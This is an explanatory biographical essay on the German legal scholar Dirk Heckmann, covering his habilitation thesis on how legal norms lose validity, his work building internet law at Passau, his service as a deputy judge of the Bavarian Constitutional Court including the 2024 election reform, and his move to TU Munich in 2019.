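# Dirk Heckmann: his career and work in German digital law

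## Legal training and the study of how laws lose their force, to 1996

Dirk Heckmann (born 1960) is a German professor of public law who has worked since the late 1990s on the law of the internet and of digital government. He holds the Chair of Law and Security in Digital Transformation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), sits on the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), and is a part-time judge of the Bavarian Constitutional Court. bidt's profile of him, *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann*, lists all three posts. His career is of interest mainly because it covers the years in which digital law became a subject of its own. The foreword to his selected writings, *Geleitwort* (2025), treats digital law as a long-established part of legal scholarship. Heckmann trained before the field took shape, and he wrote his habilitation thesis on how laws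 lose their force.

### The route to a German chair

German lawyers share the same basic training. They study law at university, take the first state examination, and then complete a clerkship (*Referendariat*), working under supervision in courts, public authorities and law firms. The clerkship ends with the second state examination, which qualifies them to become judges or attorneys. Future professors also complete a doctorate and then the habilitation, a second major thesis and examination that traditionally qualifies a scholar for a professorship and gives them the right to teach specified subjects. They then look for a chair, usually at another university.

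The training takes a long time, and the order of its stages can vary. According to the University of Mannheim's *Curriculum Vitae*, one public lawyer began studying in 1981, passed the second examination in January 1990 and finished a doctorate in 1993 while working at a professor's chair in Heidelberg. One of Heckmann's colleagues in Munich completed the doctorate before the clerkship and took ten years to go from the first examination to the habilitation, according to the dates in TUM's *Professional Experience*.

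Heckmann's field is public law, which governs the state and its dealings with citizens and includes constitutional, administrative and police law. Private law covers dealings such as sales and leases. The distinction helps decide which courts hear a dispute, and students learn a test for it. In teaching material from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026), a norm belongs to public law so far as it gives rights or duties only to a holder of state authority. A power to take the measures needed to avert a danger to public safety is therefore public law, because only the public-order authorities have it. The rules on sales are private law because they apply to any buyer, including a ministry.

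Much German legal scholarship appears in commentaries, reference books that explain a statute or field provision by provision. Courts and practitioners use them to see how others have interpreted a rule. One reviewer of Heckmann's later commentary on internet law, which juris published, gave the example of a lawyer who has to assess an alleged copyright infringement without knowing the difference between file sharing and streaming. That lawyer needs the technology and the law explained in the same place.

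Heckmann first wanted to study piano and become a composer, as he recalled in bidt's *Digitalisation is shaking the law to its foundations*. Instead, he studied law and did his clerkship in Trier, and earned his doctorate and habilitation at the University of Freiburg, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann*. That profile doesn't give the title or date of his doctoral thesis.

Heckmann worked at Thomas Würtenberger's chair in Trier and then in Freiburg. In the preface to his habilitation thesis, *Geltungskraft und Geltungsverlust von Rechtsnormen*, Heckmann (1997) thanked Würtenberger, his "academic teacher and mentor", for those years. He wrote the thesis as an assistant at Freiburg's Institute of Public Law, and the faculty considered it in the winter semester of 1995/96. Würtenberger examined it with Rainer Wahl, who was responsible for the constitutional law, and Wolfgang Frisch,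 who was responsible for the legal theory, though both read the whole thesis. Heckmann took up a chair in Passau in 1996 and finished the book there.

### The habilitation thesis

The German National Library lists *Geltungskraft und Geltungsverlust von Rechtsnormen* (1997) as volume 28 of the series *Jus publicum*, with 543 pages. The title translates roughly as "The Force of Legal Norms and the Loss of Their Validity", and the subtitle as "Elements of a Theory of the Authoritative Termination of Norm Validity". A norm here is a binding general rule of any rank, from constitutional articles through statutes and government regulations down to a town's by-laws and development plans.

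Heckmann studied how statutes cease to be valid. The constitutional lawyer Ulrich Scheuner had complained in 1973 that there was no theory of this, and Heckmann found that there was still none twenty years later. German law has strict rules for how a norm comes into force, for the sake of legal certainty, but Heckmann wrote that how a norm loses force is sometimes a matter of chance. He recalled that Hermann Jahrreiß had asked forty years earlier for a register of norms' deaths to go with the register of their births.

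Calling a norm valid can mean that people follow it, that it is morally binding, or that it is legally binding. Heckmann discussed all three senses but focused on legal validity, partly to avoid being accused of mixing methods. He still considered the other senses relevant. One of his examples was German abortion law after the Federal Constitutional Court's second abortion judgment, under which certain abortions were unlawful but not punishable. Heckmann thought such a rule is weak as a command to the pregnant woman because the state has deliberately given up most sanctions. Its purpose is to keep people aware of the rights of the unborn, and he asked whether that effect could make up for the weakness.

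The example also helps to clarify the distinction between a norm's force and its validity, on which the whole book depends. A norm's force can vary, because it rests partly on the will of the lawmaker and partly on what Heckmann called the norm situation, meaning the surrounding law and facts. He cautiously compared the loss of force to ageing. As a code grows older, judges gain freedom to develop it, and once a replacement is in sight, the existing rule is already unstable. A norm's validity does not fade in this way and lasts until somebody ends it.

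Lawmakers ordinarily end a legal norm by repeal, passing a new norm that cancels an old one of the same rank. A higher-ranking lawmaker can sometimes cancel a lower-ranking norm, as when parliament repeals a ministry's regulation, but Heckmann treated this as the exception. A norm can also contain an expiry date or a condition that will end it, which still counts as an ending by the lawmaker because the lawmaker decided it in advance. Courts with the power to review norms can annul them, which Heckmann classed as the last resort. These are the Federal Constitutional Court, the constitutional courts of the states and, for some rules below the rank of statute, the higher administrative courts.

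A lawmaker is not always free to remove a norm it has made. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, bars amendments to some principles. People who have relied on a norm may also deserve protection against its sudden removal, so a lawmaker can have more freedom to pass a norm than to remove it. According to Heckmann, the key problem is who has the power to end a norm.

His answer put him at odds with most of his colleagues, who also accepted endings in which nobody decides anything.

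| What has happened | Prevailing view, as Heckmann reported it | Heckmann's theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A norm conflicts with higher-ranking law | It is void automatically | It stays valid until the lawmaker repeals it or a competent court annuls it |
| A later norm contradicts an earlier one of the same rank | The earlier norm lapses by implication | Courts apply the later norm, but the earlier one stays valid until its repeal |
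| A norm has lost its purpose or its object | It lapses once it is obsolete | The lawmaker or a competent court has an occasion to end it |

The main argument for the right-hand column is that it is hard to know whether a norm is unlawful. Finding out takes time, the materials are ambiguous, and courts make mistakes. Heckmann went so far as to say that there are no unlawful norms, only norms that part of the legal community asserts to be unlawful while another part disputes it. He therefore proposed a rebuttable presumption that a norm is lawful, and so valid, until an authorised body decides otherwise.

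The sharp version is overstated, because two lawyers can disagree about whether a statute breaches the constitution and one of them can still be right. The theory depends only on the weaker claim that someone must have authority to settle the disagreement, and that officials and citizens must know which rules to follow in the meantime.

German practice gives this weaker point some support. An ordinary court that considers a parliamentary statute passed under the Basic Law unconstitutional must refer the question to a constitutional court rather than ignore the statute. This would be odd if the statute were already void. The Federal Constitutional Court also sometimes finds a statute unconstitutional but leaves it in force for a transitional period. Roman Herzog, a constitutional lawyer who later became federal president, had written in a commentary on the Basic Law that, with so many exceptions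 to automatic voidness, it would probably be wiser to develop a theory closer to legal reality. He added that this was not a task for a commentary. Heckmann quoted the passage in his introduction and offered his own work as a contribution to developing such a theory.

### A statute that nobody repealed

An invented case illustrates the middle row of the table. Suppose a state parliament passes a statute in 1960 requiring every inn to close at eleven at night. In 1990 the same parliament passes a statute on restaurants and bars that lets them stay open until one. The new statute has no clause about the old one. In 1991 an innkeeper serves a customer at midnight.

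The innkeeper has not broken the law on either account, but the two accounts disagree about the status of the 1960 statute. Under the maxim *lex posterior derogat legi priori*, a later law prevails over an earlier one that conflicts with it. On the prevailing view, the 1960 statute ceased to be valid in 1990 to the extent of the conflict, without being expressly repealed. Heckmann read the maxim as a rule of application, which tells a judge which of two norms to use but does not strike the other from the law. On his reading, the 1960 statute is still valid in 1991 but is not applied where it conflicts with the later law.

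The distinction matters when something else changes. Suppose parliament repeals the 1990 statute in 1995 and puts nothing in its place. If the 1960 statute lost its force in 1990, inns now have no closing time, but if the later statute had only displaced it, eleven o'clock applies again. Or suppose it is unclear whether the 1990 statute covers inns that serve no food. Two courts might well answer differently, and on the prevailing view the old statute would then be in force in one court but not in the other. A sentence in the 1990 statute repealing the old one would have avoided both problems. Heckmann's theory requires roughly that, since the lawmaker must show the will to change the law.

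He similarly asked whether a higher rule invalidates a conflicting lower one or merely takes precedence over it, as when federal law contradicts the law of a German state or European Community law contradicts national law.

### Obsolete rules and unjust ones

Much of the last chapter is about obsolescence. Courts and scholars had long worked with another maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, which means that when the reason for a law ceases, so does the law. Heckmann traced it from the eighteenth century through disputes over who must pay for church upkeep, development plans that no longer matched what stood on the ground, and the constitutional command to reunify Germany. He also discussed paragraph 1300 of the Civil Code, which gave a woman "of good repute" a claim for damages if she had slept with her fiancé and he then broke off the engagement.

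He concluded that a change in the facts can be an occasion for ending a norm but is never by itself the ground for ending it. An obsolete norm may become unlawful, and the lawmaker may then have a duty to repeal it, but the norm remains valid until someone acts. He therefore added *apud senatum* ("before the senate") to the maxim, so that it again included a body that decides. The drawback of this position is that a busy or indifferent parliament can leave obsolete rules in force for decades, and a duty to repeal them has little effect if no one can enforce it.

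Unjust statutes are a harder test for the theory that norms stay valid until an authority ends them, because it seems to cover the statutes of the Nazi state. The legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch argued after the war that a statute in intolerable conflict with justice must give way. Heckmann spent about ten pages on the problem, under a heading about coming to terms with such a past through positive law (law as enacted). He claimed that lawmakers and reviewing courts have a monopoly on ending norms only in a democratic state under the rule of law, where a parliament and independent judges can remove a bad norm. Where they are missing, there is little reason to wait for their decision.

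Baumeister's *Das Rechtswidrigwerden von Normen* (1996), a Mannheim dissertation on how norms become unlawful, defended the rival view, automatic voidness. It dealt with many of the same questions as Heckmann's work, including implied repeal and obsolescence, but Heckmann remarked in a footnote that its approach was in "clear contrast" to his own. In everyday disputes the two theories differ less than that suggests. On either theory a litigant who thinks a norm is void has to persuade a court, and Heckmann himself included a section on how close void and merely voidable norms are in substance. The theories differ mostly over the period before anyone has decided, when an official must either apply a doubtful norm or take the risk of ignoring it.

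This book is the oldest of the five key publications that TUM lists for Heckmann, and the only one on general legal theory. Its subject index has no entry for computers, data or networks.

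## Passau: building internet law as a subject, 1996 to 2019

Heckmann took up his chair at the University of Passau in 1996. In 1997, the year his habilitation thesis came out, he gave his first lecture on internet law, to the computer science faculty rather than to law students. He told bidt that for years people called his work nonsense and the internet "a trend that will pass quickly". He also thought he had been lucky, because the field was new when he took up his chair and he could help shape it from the start.

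The Bavarian government's *Bayerns Vielfalt an Engagement* (2025), a press release about seven people receiving a federal honour, describes Heckmann's lecture as "one of the first" on internet law in Germany. That is probably right, but the government was praising him and named no other lectures for comparison, so it is hard to say exactly how early he was.

It is also unclear when his chair took the name Public Law, Security Law and Internet Law. TUM uses that name for his whole time at Passau, from 1996 to 2019, but its profile was written afterwards and may use only the chair's final name. The name was in use by spring 2005, when the University of Passau (2005) referred in its magazine to a chair of public law, "in particular" security law and internet law. Security law is mainly the law of the police and the public-order authorities, so the chair combined internet law with a fairly traditional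 part of public law.

### What internet law had to bring together

Germany has no single internet code, and many of the rules that apply online were written for shops, letters and newspapers. Suppose a man in Passau sells used cameras through his own website. If another company with the same name wants his domain, the dispute falls under trade mark law and the law of names. If he has copied the manufacturer's photographs, he has a copyright problem. Contract law determines when a customer's click makes a sale binding, consumer law when the customer can return the camera, and data protection law what he may do with customers' addresses. If he leaves out information that the site must contain, a competitor can send him a formal warning and bill him for it. Registering the business online involves administrative law.

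Most of this is private law, but Heckmann's field was public law. Specialists in copyright or consumer law likewise had to deal with law outside their own fields. The argument for treating internet law as one subject is that the camera dealer and his lawyer face all these problems at once.

Lawyers also had to decide what to do when an old rule did not quite fit. Sometimes the legislature has settled this, for example by allowing an electronic form to replace a written one. Where it has not, Heckmann and Brand (2024), in *Einführung in Recht und Rechtspolitik der Digitalisierung*, recommend considering whether the old rule applies by analogy, for example with the constitutional protection of telecommunications secrecy. They also think it is a mistake to look only at existing "analogue" law, because digitalisation has produced things of its own, starting with the internet.

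### Research centres and symposia

On 14 April 2005, Heckmann opened his first research centre at Passau, the Research Centre for Legal Questions of University and Administrative Modernisation (ReH..Mo). Erwin Huber, the head of the Bavarian State Chancellery and minister for administrative reform, attended the opening. Universities were then facing tuition fees, new degrees, new budget rules and partial privatisation. Heckmann complained in the university's magazine that legal objections were holding up projects that were urgent, affordable and technically easy. He wanted to remove hurdles that were unnecessary or that politicians used only as a pretext.

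The centre was to do this through expert opinions, commissioned research, doctoral theses, events and an online advice platform. It would serve the university, the state of Bavaria and outside clients, and charge for the larger jobs. Heckmann listed data protection among the objections that held projects up, alongside data security, copyright and procedural law. He started from the position that a good lawyer finds a lawful way to do the project, and he named legal certainty as one of the centre's guiding aims.

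The centre took its later name, Research Centre for IT Law and Network Policy (For..Net), in 2011 or 2012. It held its sixth symposium under the old name in April 2011, according to the programme, the University of Passau's *Smart Life* (2011). A year later it held a symposium on anonymity as For..Net, according to the University of Passau's *Anonymität. Recht* (2012). The numbering of the symposia continued after the change.

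By 2011 the subject had moved well beyond university administration. That year's symposium was about "totally digitalised" everyday life, with talks on smart electricity meters, networked homes and the next generation of video surveillance. A Microsoft manager gave the keynote, Heckmann spoke about trust, and Bavaria's data protection commissioner joined a panel on how much data protection digital life can bear.

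The tenth symposium, in April 2015, dealt with insecure IT in healthcare, traffic and infrastructure. Its programme, the University of Passau's *Leben mit IT-Unsicherheit* (2015), lists talks by a health ministry official on the draft E-Health Act and by Martin Schallbruch of the interior ministry on the draft IT Security Act. Heckmann then analysed the strengths and weaknesses of both bills. The programme also lists him as "DJ Trackman" at the anniversary party in a Passau dance club.

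For..Net depended partly on outside partners. It gave an annual award from 2014, at first with a working group of the Chancellor's National IT Summit. Dell provided the prize money in 2015, according to idw, a German science news service, and the data protection commissioner sat on the jury. The fourteenth symposium, in April 2019, was the last before Heckmann left Passau. The University of Passau's *14. Internationales For..Net-Symposium im Zeichen der Gemeinwohlorientierung von Digitalisierung* (2019) gives its theme as digital education and attitudes.

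Heckmann also worked with people outside law as spokesman of a research training group on privacy, Research Training Group 1681. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds such groups so that doctoral students can work on a shared topic. bidt calls the group "Privacy and Digitisation" and mentions colleagues from media and cultural studies, philosophy and sociology. In 2015 the group ran talks on the day before the University of Passau's symposium, covering police surveillance of online communication, drones and what happens to a Facebook account when its owner dies.

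According to bidt, he also established the Institute for IT Security and Security Law (ISL) at Passau, which brought together the technical, economic and legal sides of IT security. Joachim Posegga, a computer scientist, came to Passau in 2009 and became the institute's head, according to the University of Passau's *Professor Joachim Posegga*. The ISL lasted until shortly after Heckmann left. The university set up a successor in February 2020, according to the Passau Institute of Digital Security's *About the Institute*.

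BaCaTeC, a centre that supports cooperation between Bavarian and Californian researchers, lists a smaller project from 2008 under Heckmann's name. The project, called eLIAS ("Electronic Law Information Agent for Security"), aimed to develop a method and a model for an electronic agent system for data and IT security. The listing contains no results, so it is evidence of an early interest in automating legal information, but not that a working system was built.

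### The commentary on internet law

Heckmann set out internet law most fully in the *juris Praxiskommentar Internetrecht*, a 771-page work first published in 2007. About a third of it was a conventional commentary on the Telemedia Act, the statute on websites and other online services. He arranged the rest by problem, more like a textbook, with chapters on domain names, copyright, e-commerce, e-government, electronic communication with the courts, and telecommunications at work.

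Beurskens, Kremer and Noack reviewed Heckmann's commentary on internet law in *Heckmann (Hrsg): juris PraxisKommentar Internetrecht* and called it a magnificent achievement in a fast-moving field with no clear boundaries. They praised the checklists and the tables of state rules but also had many complaints. The passages on open-source licences covered only the basics, and an internet provider worried about liability for its users had to look in the chapter on file sharing. None of the weekly online updates promised in the preface had appeared by the end of the year, even though the courts had been busy.

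Readers could also use a purple and black plastic mouse to scan symbols in the printed text and open the matching page online. The reviewers found the symbols distracting and the mouse cheap. They also expected that keeping the book up to date would leave Heckmann even less time for Nero and Elise, the guinea pigs he mentions in his preface.

Heckmann kept the book up to date, and it grew. The second edition came out around 2009. In a review titled *juris PraxisKommentar Internetrecht*, Rusche described its organising principle as "life situations". A reader with a question about private internet use at work, for instance, finds all the relevant law in one place. The third edition followed in 2011. According to Hoffmann, in *Heckmann, juris PraxisKommentar Internetrecht*, it had a new chapter on data protection and more on secure electronic communication, including the new identity card.

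The fourth edition, in 2014, had 1,374 pages. In his review, *juris Praxiskommentar Internetrecht*, Radke, the vice-president of a regional court, recalled that people had mocked Chancellor Angela Merkel the year before for calling the internet uncharted territory. He thought the number of new statutes Heckmann had to cover partly supported her. Radke tested the book on a lawsuit over a critical eBay rating and found it useful. He called it a standard work, and so does bidt. Neither is neutral, since Radke was writing in a journal from the book's publisher and Heckmann is a director of bidt. The book's four editions in seven years are better evidence that lawyers were buying it.

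Another edition came out in 2019. Anne Paschke of the Technical University of Braunschweig has edited the commentary with Heckmann since the seventh edition in 2021, and the eighth appeared in 2024. The reviewers of the first edition wondered whether a book about German law alone made sense for a global network. Heckmann and Brand give European Union law and policy special weight in the introduction to the eighth.

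### One provision in the commentary

In the commentary's eighth edition, for example, Heckmann and Rachut (2024) devote 215 numbered passages of the chapter on digital administration, *Digitale Verwaltung*, to paragraph 3a of the Administrative Procedure Act. The provision's short first sentence allows someone to send an electronic document so far as the recipient has "opened access" for it.

Suppose a town refuses a woman a parking permit and sends the decision to her email address because she once wrote to the town from it. She reads the email but does not object until two months later. The time limit for an objection normally starts when the authority properly notifies the person, so the town will say she is too late. She will reply that she never agreed to receive decisions by email.

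A lawyer with this case can work through the chapter roughly in order:

1. Heckmann and Rachut begin with the history and purpose of the provision, including the principle that electronic communication is voluntary. They compare the federal text with the versions in five states, because a town may have to apply state law.
2. They define the terms, such as "electronic document" and "transmission".
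3. They discuss when a recipient has opened access, and treat private and business users separately. The distinction makes sense, since a company with an email address on its letterhead can hardly be surprised by official mail there.
4. They consider partial access. The woman may have opened access for her earlier question but not for this decision, or only for certain kinds of file. She may also have closed it again.
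5. They turn to mistakes. One of their two groups of cases is this one: the authority sends an electronic document, the citizen has not opened access, but she reads it anyway.

They examine whether her actual knowledge cures the mistake in that situation, by analogy with the rules on formal service, and whether she has lost the right to complain about it. They treat decisions in the citizen's favour separately, which would not help her here. Their other group covers the reverse case, in which a citizen emails an authority that has not opened access.

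Later in the chapter, the section on notification rules covers practical problems such as messages that look like spam, full mailboxes, viruses and faults at the provider. A commentary on the Administrative Procedure Act could cover all of this too, but Heckmann's book also has the technical background, the data protection rules and the law on electronic signatures in the same volume. This makes it long, and few people will read a chapter with more than 1,200 numbered passages from beginning to end.

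### The other reference works

Heckmann's other books from these years are closer to ordinary public law. TUM lists a 2014 volume on the Administrative Procedure Act and e-government, which he produced with Bauer, Ruge, Schulz and Schallbruch, the official who presented the IT security bill in Passau a year later. It also lists the 2017 edition of *Öffentliches Recht in Bayern*, a textbook by Becker, Heckmann, Kempen and Manssen on Bavaria's constitutional, municipal, police and building law. The German states largely make their own rules in these areas, so law students in Bavaria need a book on the Bavarian ones.

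In 2019 Heckmann and Peter Gola published a commentary on the Federal Data Protection Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied directly in Germany since May 2018, and the federal act mainly fills in what the regulation leaves to member states. Readers usually need both texts, and in 2022 Gola and Heckmann combined them in one commentary.

### Two federal ethics commissions

Heckmann also sat on two commissions that advised the federal government. *Top engagement*, TUM's announcement of his appointment in Munich, lists the transport ministry's ethics commission on automated and connected driving and the Data Ethics Commission, which he joined in 2018. Each commission reported as a group, so its rules are not his personal proposals.

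The driving commission published twenty rules in June 2017. It considered automated driving justifiable only if it causes less harm than human drivers do. When a crash is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. As the system takes over the driving, responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturers, the operators and the public bodies that make the rules. The commission wanted liability to follow the same principles as for other defective products. It also wanted the car to record whether the human or the system was in control, since otherwise nobody could apply these rules after an accident.

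The Data Ethics Commission reported in October 2019, the month Heckmann started in Munich. Its best-known proposal was to regulate algorithmic systems on five levels, according to how much harm they can do. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. As risk rose, the commission proposed duties of transparency and risk assessment, then approval before use, then continuous supervision by the authorities, and finally a full or partial ban. It rejected making algorithms legal persons that could themselves be liable, and proposed instead that a company using an autonomous system should answer for it much as it answers for a human helper. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, which also ties duties to risk and bans some uses, and a directive that extends product liability to software.

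While on the Data Ethics Commission, Heckmann warned against the "total digital surveillance" of people, according to bidt. The commission also counted total surveillance among the uses of data it found ethically indefensible. He was more hopeful about health data, and thought analysing large amounts of it could improve diagnosis and treatment.

In an interview in *Chancengerechtigkeit in der digitalen Welt*, published by the insurer ARAG, Heckmann said the state must not capitulate to online abuse just because there are so many offences. He accepted that prosecuting them would take a lot of resources, but said this would last only until the first judgments had a deterrent effect. This seems optimistic, because deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught, and a few early judgments may do little to change that for people who post anonymously.

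Heckmann was more cautious about regulating AI than the commission, which had recommended an EU regulation on algorithmic systems with general rules for all sectors. In the later interview with bidt, he asked what an AI law should contain, given that a regulation is written at one point in time and the technology keeps changing. He wanted more flexible forms of legislation, such as guidelines for technical standards that industry, engineers and IT lawyers would develop together. Such standards are easier to update than a statute, but they also let the companies concerned help write their own rules.

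## Service on the Bavarian Constitutional Court since 2003

In December 2003, while Heckmann was a professor in Passau, the Bavarian state parliament elected him to the Bavarian Constitutional Court as a deputy, who sits when a full member can't. It has re-elected him as a deputy four times since. bidt correctly calls him a part-time constitutional judge, but only career judges can decide that a Bavarian law is unconstitutional.

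### What the court does

Each German state has its own constitution alongside the Basic Law. The court decides disputes about Bavaria's, which dates from 1946. Its governing statute, the Bayerischer Landtag's *Gesetz über den Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshof* (1990), lists its tasks. The court settles conflicts between the highest state institutions and rules on the validity of state elections. It can try a minister or member of parliament whom the parliament accuses of deliberately breaking the constitution or a law. It also rules on Bavarian provisions that other courts consider unconstitutional and refer to it.

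Individuals can bring two main kinds of case before the court. Someone who believes that a Bavarian authority or court has violated their own constitutional rights can bring a constitutional complaint, normally after trying the ordinary courts first. Anyone can also bring a *Popularklage*, or popular action, arguing that a Bavarian legal provision unconstitutionally restricts a fundamental right, even if the provision has not affected them. The Federal Constitutional Court has no equivalent procedure.

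If a town passes a by-law banning music in the market square after six in the evening, a violinist ordered to stop playing can sue in the administrative courts and, if she loses, has two months to bring a constitutional complaint. Even someone who plays no instrument and rarely visits the square can challenge the by-law itself with a Popularklage. Neither normally needs a lawyer before the Constitutional Court. The proceedings are free, although the court can charge up to €1,500 if a case is inadmissible or obviously unfounded.

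### Career judges and non-professional members

The court has a president, 22 other career judges and 15 non-professional members. Parliament elects the career judges to eight-year terms. Each new parliament elects the non-professional members, normally every five years.

The court's non-professional members must be at least 40 and should know public law particularly well. They should also either be qualified to serve as judges or teach law at a Bavarian university. They can't be members of parliament or the government at the same time. Heckmann, a professor of public law who turned 43 in 2003, fitted the description well.

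The composition of the bench depends on the type of case:

| Type of case | Career judges, including the president | Non-professional members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parliament's charges against a minister or one of its own members | 9 | 10 |
| Whether a Bavarian legal provision is constitutional, including every Popularklage | 9 | 0 |
| Most other cases, such as constitutional complaints and election disputes | 4 | 5 |

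The non-professional members therefore have a majority in most constitutional complaints but no vote on a Popularklage. As a deputy, Heckmann could help decide the violinist's case but not the teacher's. If the mixed bench hearing the violinist's complaint thought the by-law was unconstitutional, and the outcome depended on that question, it would have to pause the case and let the nine career judges decide the question first.

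The key question in Heckmann's habilitation thesis was who has the power to end a norm. Six years after publishing the book, he joined a court with that power, but in his role he can only take part in upholding a norm.

### Five elections as a deputy

The Bavarian parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, publishes a short notice of the results after each election to the court. Heckmann first appears in its *Wahl der nichtberufsrichterlichen Mitglieder und stellvertretenden Mitglieder des Verfassungsgerichtshofs* (2003), then in notices with almost the same title from 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2024. All five name him as a deputy on the list of the CSU, the conservative party that has led the Bavarian government throughout his service.

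| Date of notice | Full member whose deputy he was | CSU places among the 15 full members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 December 2003 | Herbert Kempfler | 11 |
| 3 December 2008 | Herbert Kempfler | 7 |
| 4 December 2013 | Peter Welnhofer | 8 |
| 11 December 2018 | Jürgen W. Heike | 6 |
| 24 January 2024 | Clemens Lückemann | 7 |

In its press release on the latest election, bidt (2024) dates the vote to 25 January. The parliament's notice already contained the results on 24 January, so bidt's date is probably one day late. The release also lists Heckmann among the "non-professional members" but omits that he is a deputy.

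A deputy's workload depends mostly on members' absences, so the deputy to a member who is rarely absent may hear few cases. Before each year begins, the career judges adopt a plan that sets out the benches and who stands in for whom. Once a bench has started deliberating, the same judges finish the case, and a deputy takes over only if one of them leaves or is unavailable for a long time.

A deputy does not automatically inherit the seat. When parliament replaced Heike in the middle of the 2018 term, it chose Bernd Weiß, who had been deputy to a different member, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's notice of July 2022. Heckmann was Heike's deputy. The notice contains nothing about him, but he presumably stayed on as deputy to Weiß.

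### Decisions without named votes

It is unclear which cases Heckmann has helped to decide. Even a complete list would reveal little about his views. The judges who take part in a decision sign it, but they must keep their deliberations and votes secret. A judge who disagrees can write a dissenting opinion, which the court attaches without naming the judge. The parties can inspect the case file but have no right to learn from it who wrote the dissent.

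The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 11. Juni 2025* (2025), on the state election of October 2023, is an example of the mixed bench's work, though there is no evidence that Heckmann sat on the case. Bavarians have two votes, one for a candidate in their constituency and one in their wider electoral district. If a party wins more constituencies in a district than its share of the vote would give it, it keeps the extra seats, and other parties receive balancing seats to compensate. In 2023 the CSU won 11 extra seats and three other parties received a total of 12 balancing seats, so the parliament grew from 180 members to 203.

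Sixteen voters challenged the result. They argued that nobody had voted on the 23 additional seats, and that 12 seats could hardly be needed to balance 11. They also argued that Bavaria could not allow such seats after the federal parliament had changed its own election law in 2023 to get rid of them.

The court dismissed the application. The Bavarian constitution expressly permits both kinds of seat, and the court held that the federal reform did not bring this into conflict with the Basic Law, which requires state constitutions to follow certain common principles. It also found that the election was direct because all members owe their seats to the election result, whether they won a constituency or entered through a list.

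The voters had also demanded 180 constituencies instead of 91. The court doubted whether it could consider this demand, because parliament checks an election first and a voter can't raise new objections in court afterwards. These voters had told parliament that they wanted the additional constituencies only for future elections. The court left the question open because the demand failed anyway.

A mixed bench could settle the whole dispute because it considered the election law constitutional. If it had considered the rule on balancing seats unconstitutional, it would have had to refer that question to the career judges.

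### What a party nomination shows

Heckmann's place on the CSU list does not show that he belongs to the party or follows its line. The statute does not require party membership, but until 2024 every non-professional member and deputy needed a nomination from one of the party groups in parliament, which divided the 15 places according to their size.

The lists have included many academics as well as well-known politicians, such as the former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger for the liberal FDP in 2018. In 2024, two other professors, Max-Emanuel Geis and Ferdinand Wollenschläger, were deputies on the CSU list, and Professor Stephan Lorenz was a full member for the Free Voters, the CSU's coalition partner.

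Five nominations over twenty years suggest that the CSU group was satisfied with Heckmann, or at least had no serious objection to him. It nominated him again even in 2018, when it had only six places for full members and six for deputies. But because votes are secret and dissents anonymous, outsiders can't check whether any nominee favours the party that nominated them.

### The 2024 reform

The January 2024 vote that re-elected Heckmann also led parliament to change the election procedure. The far-right AfD was entitled to nominate two full members and their deputies. Parliament voted on the nominees as a block, so rejecting the AfD's candidates would have left the court incomplete and its rulings open to challenge. The Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD) refused to vote for them. The CSU and the Free Voters reluctantly voted for them and promised a reform.

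The four parties introduced a joint bill, which parliament first debated on 14 May (Bayerischer Landtag, *Protokollauszug 18. Plenum*, 2024). Michael Hofmann of the CSU argued that parliament should not have to elect people who might disregard the constitution. He also thought that judges would have a stronger mandate if parliament chose them from a larger field. Jürgen Mistol of the Greens and Felix Locke of the Free Voters both said that members needed a real choice.

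Christoph Maier of the AfD called the bill an attack on democracy and objected to its effect on minority rights. The old procedure gave each group places in proportion to its size. Under the new one, a simple majority would decide which opposition candidates joined the court, and Maier warned that this could hurt the Greens and the SPD as well. He pointed out that many other German states protect the opposition by requiring a two-thirds majority for constitutional judges.

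Parliament passed the reform on 17 July 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. The text is in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Beschluss des Bayerischen Landtags* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The groups that support the government nominate candidates for one list, and the opposition groups nominate candidates for another.
2. The government list receives a share of the 15 places that matches those groups' joint share of seats in parliament. The remaining places go to the opposition list.
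3. Each group may nominate as many people as its list has places.
4. All members of parliament vote on both lists, for individual candidates. They have as many votes as there are places on the list and can't give one candidate more than one vote.
5. Parliament elects the deputies separately, in the same way.

The CSU and the Free Voters won 122 of the 203 seats in the 2023 parliamentary election. The formula would give them nine places and the opposition six, one more than the opposition received in January 2024. The AfD could have nominated six candidates for full membership instead of two (Hofmann said five in the debate), but it could not have counted on any of them being elected.

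Maier was right that the reform gives the majority power over the opposition's places. Hofmann replied, correctly, that candidates had always needed a majority, but under the old system the majority could reject an opposition group's nominees only by leaving places empty. Now it can fill those places with other opposition candidates, so a single group can lose all of its places even though the opposition as a whole keeps its share.

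The debate also returned to whether anything can be inferred about a judge from who nominated them. Maier asked if Hofmann knew of any case in which the AfD's existing judges had failed in their duties. Hofmann named none and replied that he considered the party a danger to democracy. Mistol gave a more specific reason, which was that one of the AfD's nominees had attended a demonstration in Berlin in August 2020 at which some protesters tried to storm the Reichstag. This is a better argument because it concerns the candidate's own conduct, although attending the demonstration does not mean the candidate joined the attempt.

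The reform did not remove anyone from office, and the new lists will first apply after the next regular state election, due in 2028. If Heckmann stands again, members of parliament will be able to vote for or against him individually.

### Judging and research

When bidt announced Heckmann's re-election, he said that digitalisation and the rule of law were more closely linked than ever. He mentioned deepfakes and disinformation as risks, and new AI as an opportunity. He said his work as a constitutional judge and his research "go hand in hand".

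Heckmann's expertise would help in some cases, such as a complaint about the police searching someone's phone. But a direct challenge to a Bavarian surveillance law would usually reach the court as a Popularklage or a referral from another court, and he would have no vote on it. He can comment more freely on such laws outside the court, including in the expert opinions he writes for parliaments. Those opinions could keep him off a case, because the parties can challenge a judge they have reason to consider biased.

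## TU Munich and bidt, 2019 to 2026

On 1 October 2019, after 23 years in Passau, Heckmann took up the new Chair of Law and Security in Digital Transformation at TUM. The university announced that the chair would work on how the legal system must absorb new technology and how it could use technology that enforces the law automatically.

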